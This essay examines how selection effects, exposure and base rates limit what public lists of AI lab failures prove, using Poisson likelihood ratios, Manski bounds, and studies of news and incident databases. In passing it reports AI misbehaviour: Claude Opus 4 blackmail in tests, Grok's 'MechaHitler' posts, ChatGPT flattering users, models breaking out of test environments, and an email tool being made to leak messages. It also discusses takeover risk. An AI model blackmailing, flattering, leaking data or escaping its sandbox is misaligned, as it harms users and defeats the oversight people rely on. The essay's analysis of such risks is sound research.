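# Selection effects and base rates in judging AI labs by their failures

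## The argument from lab failures

A small number of companies, known in the field as labs, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do, and some researchers, including some who work at the labs, think such a system could escape human control and kill everyone. This worry leads some people to argue that nobody should trust the labs with a technology that could end human life, because their public record contains one lapse after another.

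The argument depends on a list of failures that is not a random sample. Reporters, critics, departing employees and the labs' own press offices decided what to make public. Some of this selection makes the labs look worse than they are, because uneventful weeks don't make the news, and some makes them look better, because a company can keep much of its bad news private. One can ask what such a list proves without first settling how dangerous advanced AI is.

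### The case at its strongest

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their main, technical claim is that no team using anything like present methods can build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, without causing a catastrophe. The labs' conduct is their second argument. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say that even if a safe method existed, they would expect an AI company to "fumble anyway", given the competence and seriousness they see today.

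They argue that lapses in small matters can carry over to a much harder one, partly because the market does not reliably remove companies that cut corners. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's management played down flaws in the flight control system behind the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, yet both firms are still giants. They also warn against assuming that a rich company full of experts must know what it is doing. They think an organisation that looks incompetent at a skill usually is, if that skill matters little to its profits. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* gives the example of a bank that still demands gibberish passwords, years after the person who wrote the official American guidelines apologised for recommending them.

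Other critics base their argument almost entirely on how the labs behave. Their model of a serious attempt at alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) is the Apollo programme, with its extensive simulations and plans for unlikely mishaps. They say the labs instead drop safety promises that become hard to keep, lobby against regulation and hope that AI will solve alignment for them. They conclude that a good outcome would be luck and that the chance of extinction is at least 25 percent. If the record of lab conduct turns out to be a skewed sample, it would weaken this argument more than Soares and Yudkowsky's.

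### What such a list contains

An episode is a single publicly known event that someone cites as evidence of how careful a lab is. A typical list mixes different kinds of episodes. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy the promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Google DeepMind published a six-page safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model three weeks after releasing the model, and Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that the delay drew an angry letter. xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, after the company had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. OpenAI released tools that let ChatGPT handle a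 user's email, and outsiders soon found ways to make it leak private messages. OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was working out how to align a superintelligence, collapsed in 2024 after researchers complained of negligence.

The most recent examples are from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

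A count of these failures means little on its own because they are different kinds of failure. A withdrawn promise is evidence about a company's resolve under pressure, while an email tool that leaks data is evidence about its security testing.

### Theory, stated odds and missing plans

Only part of the case against the labs rests on their failures. The theoretical part would stand even if no lab had ever failed. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Soares and Yudkowsky's reason is that engineers must get alignment right while the AI is too weak to resist correction, and will have no second attempt once it is strong.

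Another part of the argument rests on odds that the labs' own leaders have given. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, also from the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky compare this with the standard of bridge engineers, who generally aim for a probability of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's figure is 10,000 to 25,000 times higher. They write that governments would immediately close a bridge that had that chance of killing even one person. They take Amodei's calm as a sign of an engineering culture that has grown used to extreme risk.

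Unlike a bridge engineer, who calculates risk from measurements, Amodei is guessing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, gives 10 to 20 percent himself and calls all such numbers "gut feeling". Soares and Yudkowsky reply that a guess can be too low as easily as too high, and that engineers who cannot calculate their risk have more cause for worry, which seems right. A larger problem with the comparison is that the engineer's number covers one bridge, while Amodei's covers the whole technology, including everyone else who may build or misuse it. The head of a perfectly careful lab could still say 25 percent because of what rivals might do. The odds are therefore good evidence about the size of the danger and the labs' willingness to proceed, but weaker evidence about how careful any one lab is.

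Newspapers may favour the more alarming estimates, but these can be checked against a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. That is still 5,000 times the bridge engineers' ceiling.

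Soares and Yudkowsky also complain that the companies' leaders cannot set out even a mildly detailed plan. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly conceded much of this. Hubinger wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Settling whether a plan exists does not require a representative sample, because a lab that has one can publish it.

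So the complaint that critics have hand-picked the failures applies to the episodes, not to the theory, the odds or the missing plan. Those three also cannot make up for a bad sample of failures. Someone who believes the theory may find each new episode more convincing than they should.

### The reply that the wider case lacks evidence

Some opponents attack the theory instead. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Soares and Yudkowsky offer parables where they need data. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The supplement gives six pieces of evidence for "alien drives" in AI, including blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, Grok's antisemitism and ChatGPT's flattery of its users. The three object that all six are recognisably human vices. They add that such behaviour is rare. Millions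 of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they hardly ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. If the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences, no present observation can count against it.

S.K.'s LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* answers the essay line by line. S.K. points out that no existing model could take over or survive without human help, so a model would gain nothing by trying, and the lack of attempts is poor evidence of good motives. Grok's outburst also didn't require a hostile user, since an instruction from xAI's own staff was enough to cause it.

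This dispute is mostly about motives inside AI systems. Whether Grok's antisemitism reflected human or alien motives hardly matters for judging xAI, which released the product either way. But the point about rarity does apply to companies. Five bad outputs in a hundred conversations is a much worse record than five in a hundred million, and lists of episodes seldom include the total number of conversations.

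### Some terms, with everyday examples

A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because some events are more likely than others to be seen and counted. Furious or delighted diners, for example, are more likely to review a restaurant than people who had an ordinary dinner. The same effect can hide trouble, since a diner who falls ill two days later may blame something else and never write a review. In *New page: Integrity*, the compiler of AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI labs on safety, acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic collect more entries partly because they talk and promise more in public. Anthropic's withdrawn pause, for instance, counts as a broken promise only because Anthropic had promised to pause. The compiler knew of no such incidents at xAI, "since they never talk about safety stuff", and warned readers not to infer that xAI was trustworthy.

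*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. If two drivers each scrape the car twice in a year, but one drives a taxi sixty hours a week and the other drives only to church on Sundays, the taxi driver has far fewer scrapes per hour of driving. For a chatbot, exposure might be the number of conversations, and for a safety policy, it might be the number of promises that fell due.

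A *base rate* is the number of failures in a comparable group divided by the group's exposure. Someone planning a kitchen learns more from the share of all kitchen jobs that go over budget than from a friend's story about one that did. Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar point about bridge contractors. A veteran who puts the chance of an overrun at 20 percent may have records to support it, but a first-time builder who gives the same figure has no basis for it. They think the labs' odds are as unsupported as the first-time builder's.

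The group from which one takes a base rate is called the *reference class*. An insurer pricing cover for a nineteen-year-old farmhand could use the rate for teenagers, farm workers or country drivers, and would get a different price from each. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, calls choosing the reference class the real challenge of such forecasting. He thinks AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities) has no close precedent and needs a new approach. If he is right, the way earlier industries became safer is no reassurance about AGI, but the bridge comparison also can't serve as a forecast and only illustrates what care looks like elsewhere.

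A lab's care is *adequate* if it is good enough for the danger the lab handles. The same padlock can be adequate for a garden shed but not for a jeweller's shop.

### Adequate by what standard?

Without a standard, "inadequate" has no definite meaning, and people who agree on every episode can still disagree about the verdict. Soares and Yudkowsky take an example from medicine, citing Hyman and Silver. By the 1950s anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 encounters, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades, at more than a hundred times its present level. Hyman and Silver suspect that anaesthetists had grown used to a rate that was exemplary by the standards of health care, which was the wrong comparison.

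One possible standard for judging a lab is how ordinary companies behave. Banks keep foolish password rules and carmakers have cheated on tests, so a late safety report looks unremarkable by comparison, and a lab could meet this standard. Soares and Yudkowsky say that Anthropic in particular benefits from observers who are "grading on a curve", crediting it with restraint that would earn no praise in a normal industry.

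A stricter standard might come from other dangerous industries. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks labs to prove that they can keep the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, or roughly 1 percent a year, which is about a million times Russell's limit. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, by a physicist whose colleagues built missile guidance systems, also describes the habits such work requires. Organisations study their faults and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) in depth, and people care about getting things right when nobody is watching. But both standards come from mature industries, and practice was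 looser in the early years of reactors, aircraft and medicines.

The last possible standard is what the danger requires, regardless of how other industries perform. Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions* in 2017 for a researcher who wanted to know what a good AGI project would look like, and it grades strictly. A project's security is only "improving" if your little brother can't steal its secrets, and "adequate" if a major government can't steal them unnoticed without unusual effort. Yudkowsky thought no project at the time came close to deserving a researcher's help.

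People who adopt this standard still disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development, because advanced AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying that limit separately to each new model, because at 2 percent per release, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 35 releases. Even a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but Häggström hesitates to base a ban on that figure because decision theory works badly for tiny probabilities of vast losses. Häggström does insist that developers must show the risk is small before they release a model.

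The standard that labs must meet also depends on whether they will get second chances. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, in which developers can spot faults and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. On that view, a lab that fails in public and then fixes the fault is doing what made cars and planes safe. Soares and Yudkowsky take little comfort from a record of such fixes, because they think the failure that matters is one after which nobody can fix anything.

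## What a selected list of failures can prove

Whichever standard of adequacy one adopts, one still has to get from a list of public failures to a judgement about how often a lab fails. The expected length of the list depends on three things:

Expected public failures = exposure × failure rate × inclusion probability

The *failure rate* is the share of occasions on which a lab gets something wrong. The *inclusion probability* is the chance that a failure ends up on the list. Suppose two labs each make 1,000 safety decisions in a year, such as whether to postpone a release or whether a security test was thorough enough. The careful lab gets 1 percent wrong and the careless lab 5 percent. If 40 percent of failures become public at both labs, the careful lab should expect 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 4 public failures, and the careless lab 20.

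An outsider can't tell how careful a lab is from its number of public failures alone. A count of 20 could come from the careless lab, but a careful lab that made 5,000 decisions would also expect 20, as would a lab that mishandled 2 percent of 1,000 decisions and disclosed every failure.

Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, faced the same problem with the crime figures that American colleges must publish. In the standard statistical model, the number of reports depends only on the true rate multiplied by the probability of reporting, so different pairs of values with the same product fit the data equally well. Some colleges with tens of thousands of students had no reported assaults, and no one can tell from the reports alone whether those campuses were safe or their students did not report assaults. Bradshaw and Blei needed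 outside information to distinguish the two, and they took it from a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) likewise calls it "extremely challenging" to separate true events from reporting habits without such context.

### How far twelve failures should move an observer

Suppose a careful lab expects 4 failures on the public record, a careless lab expects 20, and the record shows 12. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Some forensic scientists want expert witnesses to use such ratios in court. The University of Dundee's *Quantifying probative value* explains that the expert would state the ratio, and the judge or jury would reason from it to a conclusion.

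If failures are independent and the expected number is m, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k failures as m^k × e^(−m) / k!, where e is about 2.718. The careful lab has a 0.064 percent chance of having exactly 12 failures, and the careless lab has a 1.8 percent chance. The ratio of the second to the first is 5^12 × e^(−16), or about 27, so the 12 failures favour "careless" by about 27 to 1.

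These figures leave out what the observer believed beforehand, so they are not the odds that the lab is careless. Someone who started at 9 to 1 in favour of "careful" should end at about 3 to 1 in favour of "careless", while someone who started at 99 to 1 should still favour "careful", but only by 3.6 to 1.

The ratio also depends on which two hypotheses one compares. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (Error Statistics, 2014) disputes the statistician Richard Royall's view that observations are only ever evidence about one hypothesis against another, never about a single hypothesis. It argues that knowing one hypothesis to be less likely than another gives no evidence for or against either. The example supports this objection, because neither lab was likely to show exactly 12 failures. A middling lab that mishandles 3 percent of its decisions would average 12, and the record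 favors it over the careless lab by about 6.5 to 1 and over the careful lab by nearly 180 to 1. Comparing only "careful" and "careless" can therefore strongly favor a hypothesis that fits the record badly.

### When the careful lab looks worse

So far both labs have had the same inclusion probability. Now suppose the careful lab investigates its mistakes and publishes 80 percent of them, while the careless lab overlooks or buries most of its own, so that only 10 percent become public. The careful lab now expects 8 public failures and the careless lab 5. The same 12 failures now favour "careful" by (8/5)^12 × e^(−3), or about 14 to 1, even though neither lab has changed how well it makes decisions.

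Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors. Instead, across eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Edmondson's explanation is that detected error rates depend on both the errors people make and their willingness to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. The sample is small, and the result doesn't prove that the well-led units made fewer errors, but it shows that ranking groups by known errors can make the better-run group look worst.

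The bias could also run the other way. Reporters may dig harder at a lab with a bad reputation, and its unhappy staff may talk more. If 80 percent of the careless lab's failures became public and only 10 percent of the careful lab's, the expected numbers of public failures would be 40 and 1, and a list of 12 would favour "careless" by about 190 to 1. An observer who used the original ratio of 27 to 1 would then be too lenient. Because the careless lab fails five times as often in this example, the careful lab's expected list is longer only if its failures are more than five times as likely to become public.

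Outsiders can sometimes use the list itself to estimate how likely a failure was to be included. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) does this for incidents that residents report, using duplicate reports. The first report establishes that an incident exists, and the later ones show how readily people report it. If every failure at a lab attracted independent reports at the same average rate, and 80 percent of failures became public, about 40 percent of the known failures would have a single report. If only 10 percent became public, about 95 percent would. So if nearly every known failure at a lab had a single report, there are probably many more that nobody has reported.

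News outlets that copy one another are not independent sources. Some failures are also kept so secret that nobody outside a small team could ever report them, and no one can work out how many of these there are from duplicate reports of other failures.

### How the compiler chose

The probability that a failure is included also depends on who makes the list. Yudkowsky explained why in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Read the Sequences), an essay he wrote long before the book. In his example, a coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favors heads could then be "almost anything", depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

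If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, the report favours the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the report favours the tails-biased coin by 16 to 1. If the speaker wanted to make a case for heads and would have reported any three heads that turned up, the report favours the heads-biased coin by only about 1.4 to 1, because even the tails-biased coin gives at least three heads 70 percent of the time.

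A critic who sets out to list ten failures is like the speaker who wanted three heads. At the original exposure of 1,000 decisions and an inclusion probability of 40 percent, stopping at ten hardly matters. The careful lab has less than a 1 percent chance of supplying ten public failures, while the careless lab almost always can, so a full list favours "careless" by about 120 to 1. At 10,000 decisions, the careful lab would average 40 public failures and the careless one 200, so either could almost certainly fill the list. The likelihood ratio is then almost exactly 1. Because the critic stopped at ten, the list is almost no evidence of which lab it is, although a complete count would still separate the two easily.

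Both results bear on how to treat a one-sided case. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that a convincing case for a false claim is usually hard to build, so a critic who builds one has provided some evidence. That holds at 1,000 decisions but hardly at all at 10,000. Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because someone selected it. People who already know the subject have no reason to suppose that an opponent's selection is hiding facts that are new to them and support their own view. The worry applies most to people hearing about the labs for the first time, from one side only.

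### A million true examples

Scott Alexander's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers*, published on Slate Star Codex, illustrates the problem of large exposure. The essay opens with a long list of cardiologists who did unnecessary surgery for money, harassed colleagues or, in one case, hired a hitman, until the reader begins to suspect that something is wrong with the profession. Alexander then admits that he has no evidence that cardiologists behave worse than anyone else, and that he chose them because one had been rude on the telephone.

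The essay builds on what Alyssa Vance named the *Chinese robber fallacy*, in which someone attacks a group over a problem that other groups have just as badly. There are more than a billion Chinese people. If one in a thousand is a robber, a hostile writer can supply a million true examples without showing that Chinese people are unusually prone to robbery. Most people know not to generalise from one example, but fewer realise that a million selected examples may be no better as evidence.

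Alexander also asks readers who have heard many stories of police brutality how many police officers there are in America. Most would have to guess, and someone who guesses 100,000 would calculate a rate of brutality ten times as high as someone who guesses a million. People can also make this mistake in the police's favor. In 2015, 58 percent of likely voters told pollsters that there was a "war on police", though the year was on course to be one of the safest for American officers since the nineteenth century.

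*Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay by Gwern, applies the same reasoning to news. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood's law holds that an ordinary person should experience a "miracle" about once a month because so many things happen. If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening to each person in a given month, it will happen about eight times a month among eight billion people, and the media can report all eight. A reader can learn something about a village of 100 from ten stories of bad behaviour there, but almost nothing about the other inhabitants of a "global village" of ten billion from ten such stories, even if every story is accurate.

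How far this excuses the labs depends on how many chances they had to fail. A popular chatbot has so many conversations that a collector could fill a book with appalling replies even if the product is very reliable. Major model releases are much rarer. Google DeepMind's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was one failure out of a small number of chances to publish on time, and a handful of late reports would be a poor record at any lab. The same goes for withdrawn promises, since no lab has made thousands of promises. Critics can therefore answer the Chinese robber objection better with failures of this kind than with strange chatbot replies.

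A lab also differs from a nation in that its mistakes come from the same leadership, budget and review process. A single mistake may therefore expose a weakness that affects thousands of other decisions, whereas one robber reveals little about the other people in a nation of a billion.

But a simple count is less reliable when failures share a cause. Gwern recalls a wave of threats against American Jewish institutions after the 2016 election, which many people took as a sign of rising antisemitism. One man in Israel turned out to have made a large share of them. A reader may also see one alarming incident dozens of times, in retellings that omit the source. Twelve headlines about four failures count as four failures, the number expected from the careful lab in the example. Even 12 distinct failures are weaker evidence if they share causes. If each underlying fault, such as an understaffed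 review team, leads to three public failures, 12 failures represent four faults, and the likelihood ratio falls from 27 to about 3.

The kind of failure can be more informative than its frequency. Gwern notes that airliners have become so safe that they no longer crash for mundane reasons, such as a propeller falling off. The remaining accidents tend to be bizarre because they require several safeguards to fail at once. By that test, a bizarre failure that was hard to foresee is compatible with good engineering, while a mundane one suggests that basic safeguards were missing. Grok's antisemitic output looks more like the mundane kind, because it followed from an instruction that xAI's own staff had written.

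### The range without any assumptions

The worked example gave the inclusion probability, but in practice nobody knows it. The economist Charles Manski has spent decades studying what we can conclude without guessing such numbers. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) starts with the observed cases and then considers every possible value for the missing ones, from the best to the worst.

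Suppose a lab has made 1,000 decisions. Outsiders know that it mishandled 12 and handled 100 well, but they have no information about the other 888. If the lab handled all 888 well, its failure rate is 1.2 percent. If it mishandled all of them, the rate is 90 percent. The data alone can't rule out any rate in between. The range is 88.8 percentage points wide because outsiders have no information about 88.8 percent of the decisions.

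Critics cannot narrow this range much by finding more failures. Ten more would raise the bottom from 1.2 to 2.2 percent and leave the top at 90 percent. Only evidence of decisions that went well can lower the top, and the lab holds most of it.

People usually treat the visible cases as a fair sample of the whole, which here gives 12 failures out of 112, or 10.7 percent. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski thinks it is rarely credible when researchers merely observe a population, because whatever hides a case is often related to how the case turned out. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions sharper but less believable.

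Even when a sample isn't representative, a weaker assumption about how it was selected can narrow the range of possible rates. Manski and Molinari (2020) did this in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020 Illinois had tested about 0.5 percent of its people, so without assumptions about the untested, the possible infection rates spanned more than 99 percentage points. Because those tested mostly had symptoms or had been close to someone infected, Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to have caught the virus than tested ones. With a plausible range for the accuracy of the tests, that put the infection rate between 0.1 and 51.7 percent. In Italy the same method showed that at most 8.6 percent of infected people had died. The figure among confirmed cases was higher, at 12.5 percent, because testing had focused on people who were sick.

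The matching assumption for a lab is that its unseen decisions went wrong no more often than the visible ones. In the example, this narrows the failure rate to between 1.2 and 10.7 percent. The assumption is reasonable if bad news gets out more easily than good. But if the lab advertises its successes and conceals its failures, the unseen decisions went wrong at least as often as the visible ones, and the rate lies between 10.7 and 90 percent. Defenders who think the press exaggerates and critics who think the labs hide things can therefore agree on every known case and still arrive at ranges that share only the 10.7 percent endpoint. Better evidence about the unseen decisions would do more to settle their dispute than another dozen known cases.

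The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case method like this one for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the ranges were too wide to be useful. A range from 1.2 to 90 percent is little help for a decision that has to be made soon. Manski replies that a precise answer is no better if it rests on an assumption nobody believes, and that a wide range at least shows people which assumption they disagree about.

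In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) recommend Manski's bounds for research on AI incidents because public databases over-represent conspicuous events. They also want researchers to record how many AI systems are in use, since an incident rate can't be calculated without that number.

### Which claims need a fair sample

One confirmed case is enough to prove that something has happened, however the case was found and whatever the rate. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments, that showed such breakouts were possible, regardless of how many tests had passed without incident. The case does have to be genuine, and because strange stories spread most widely, a single report needs careful checking even when it is popular.

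The FAA, the American aviation regulator, warns that voluntary reports from pilots and others should not generally be used to measure trends or how common a problem is, but it considers them potentially "very effective for identifying hazards". Engineers can likewise use a list of lab failures to decide what to fix, and regulators can use it to decide what to test for, even if the list is too unrepresentative to show how common failures are.

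The claim that one careless lab is enough for disaster concerns the worst lab. If four labs never mishandled a decision and a fifth mishandled 5 percent, the average would be 1 percent, but that wouldn't make the fifth lab any less dangerous. A critic making this claim is therefore right to look for the worst lab, but still has to show that it is careless and that it could cause a disaster. A few episodes may not establish either. A single episode can be enough if it was grave in itself, or if the standard allows no failures of that kind. On Soares and Yudkowsky's view that nobody gets a second attempt at aligning a superintelligence, even the careful lab's 10 mishandled decisions a year are alarming if any of them could be fatal.

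A claim that a lab "usually" cuts corners, or does so in one case out of twenty, is about a rate, so supporting it requires both the exposure and the inclusion probability. Claims about trends require both too. Between 2014 and 2018, the number of sexual assaults reported at American colleges rose by nearly 50 percent while the number of students barely changed. Either more assaults were taking place or more victims were coming forward, and Bradshaw and Blei found signs that reporting had increased. A growing list of AI failures could likewise mean that labs have become more prone to failure, that more failures become public, or that labs now do far more than they did. Better reporting can explain only part of a large enough rise, because at most 100 percent of failures can become public. If 40 percent already do, greater openness could multiply the count by at most 2.5, which would not account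 for a tenfold rise.

Ranking labs by failure rate requires knowing each lab's exposure and the probability that its failures are included in the list. If one lab has three times as many entries as another, its failure rate is higher only if its exposure multiplied by its inclusion probability is less than three times the other's. A lab that made twice as many decisions, and whose failures were one and a half times as likely to become public, would have three times as many entries at the same failure rate.

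## How news outlets and incident databases pick events

Most people learn about AI labs' failures from the news, and public databases of AI failures get most of their entries from it too. A failure's chance of being included therefore depends heavily on whether a journalist thinks it makes a good story.

### What readers click on

Some of the best evidence that bad news attracts readers comes from Upworthy, an American website famous in the 2010s for its clickbait. Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with about 53,700 headlines and 205 million views. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, while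 each extra positive word lowered it by 1 percent.

The effect is reliable but small. On average, 1.39 percent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, and one more negative word would bring in about three extra clicks per 10,000 views. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, later found that a server fault had probably spoiled the random assignment in some tests and may have affected up to 22 percent of all tests. When Robertson and colleagues left out the doubtful tests, their results hardly changed.

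Words associated with sadness in a headline attracted clicks, but words associated with fear reduced them, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. Words associated with anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share in public. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points out that such sharing would give journalists a reason to write more negative articles.

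Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) measured physical reactions to news in 17 countries, instead of clicks. According to the University of Michigan, participants watched seven BBC World News stories in random order while finger sensors recorded their pulse and skin conductance, which rises with arousal. People reacted more strongly to negative stories on average, but the difference was not statistically significant in every country and varied greatly between individuals. The researchers concluded that good news has a large audience too.

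Both studies are about audiences, not how editors choose stories. Each Upworthy test compared headlines for the same story, so it can show that "AI model lies to user" would get more clicks than a gentler wording, but not that an editor would choose that story over one about a smooth product launch. Upworthy's own headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

### What editors choose

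*Manufacturing Pessimism* reviews research showing that editors tend to put very negative, large or unexpected events on front pages and high in the running order, and that broadcasters like to lead with crime and violence. An AI model breaking into a stranger's computer is both negative and unexpected, so editors would probably give it more prominence than a smooth release.

Editors' preference for bad news somewhat supports the assumption that a lab's unseen decisions went wrong no more often than its visible ones. But editors can't report a failure that the lab has kept secret.

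Journalists' interests also change, so a kind of failure can fade from the news without becoming rarer. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, sorted news reports about AI failures by topic. Coverage of robot accidents declined after 2018 while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing, and reports about chatbots surged after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, divides more recent coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

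The number of reported AI incidents is rising, but so is the amount of news about AI. According to the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database that collects incident reports automatically, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation about the monitor, describes the share as stable. Neither account suggests that the press increasingly favors bad news about AI. They also don't show that AI is becoming safer, because the share is based on the number of news events rather than how often people use AI.

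### Six filters

A journalist can only write about a failure that somebody has noticed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database:

- *Detection*: the harm happens and somebody could notice it.
- *Attribution*: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
- *Recording*: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
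- *Disclosure*: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- *Capture*: the database picks up the report.
- *Scope*: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

An event's chance of entering the database is the product of its chances of passing each filter, so modest disadvantages compound quickly. With six filters, an event with a 90 percent chance of passing each one has a 53 percent chance of being included, while an event with a 50 percent chance at each has a 1.6 percent chance, 34 times lower.

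Mengesha and colleagues think that sudden, dramatic harm to consumers is the most likely to reach the news and incident databases, especially if the victims speak English, have money and complain loudly. Their example is an American chatbot that produces something shocking, which goes viral and forces the company to issue a statement. Grok's "MechaHitler" posts fit this description well. Algorithmic bias that victims challenge in court is less likely to be recorded, and slow, diffuse harm is the least likely. If a bank in a non-English-speaking country uses AI that unfairly marks down applicants from certain postcodes, no single applicant may be able to afford a lawsuit, no reporter may write about it, and the bank may eventually replace the system without anyone having identified the problem.

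The AI Incident Database, which supplied the reports that Chen and colleagues sorted, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause and Google DeepMind's late safety report hardly fit that definition, so someone who judged the labs only by the database would probably miss them.

### How the two main databases collect entries

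The AI Incident Database began with a research assistant who searched Google, read promising links from the first three pages of results, and left out cases that were hypothetical, academic or harmless. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* warns that the collection represents "public incidents" and not every incident known to have occurred.

Volunteers now submit most of the reports, and human editors check them. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so what they read affects what the database contains.

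The editors' searches also affect which incidents enter the database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 109 incidents that the database gained between February and April 2026. Some were Croatian scam videos from 2023 and 2024, which had gone unrecorded until Atherton, an editor there, began searching news from the Balkans. Atherton calls the public record "always a fraction" of what happens. The number of entries can therefore rise or fall with the quality of the search. Chen and colleagues attribute an apparent dip in 2022 to limited data collection.

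Most of the entries are weak evidence of how careful a lab is. Scams and consumer fraud using faked images, voices or video made up the largest group in Atherton's batch, with 22 entries. Reports on such scams often don't identify the AI tool. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, the press names Meta, which owns them, even if the scammer used another company's AI. Meta's tally may therefore include failures of its social networks that don't involve its AI models, while the company that made the tool goes unnoticed.

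The OECD monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AI models then pick out the incidents, which have caused harm, and the "hazards", which plausibly could. About 1,000 AI-related events a day yield between 10 and 30 entries. The OECD accepts that these are probably only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide.

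Automation lets the monitor cover far more news, but it also inflates the count. The monitor groups articles about an event for four days, and articles published after that are likely to appear as a separate event. The events it lists as hazards include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could cause asset prices to collapse, and Nvidia and SpaceX's announcement of a data centre in orbit. In December 2026 it combined real cyberattacks on the Canadian government and a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network into one entry, which it classed as an incident. Counting tests as harm makes a lab's record look worse just because its models were tested.

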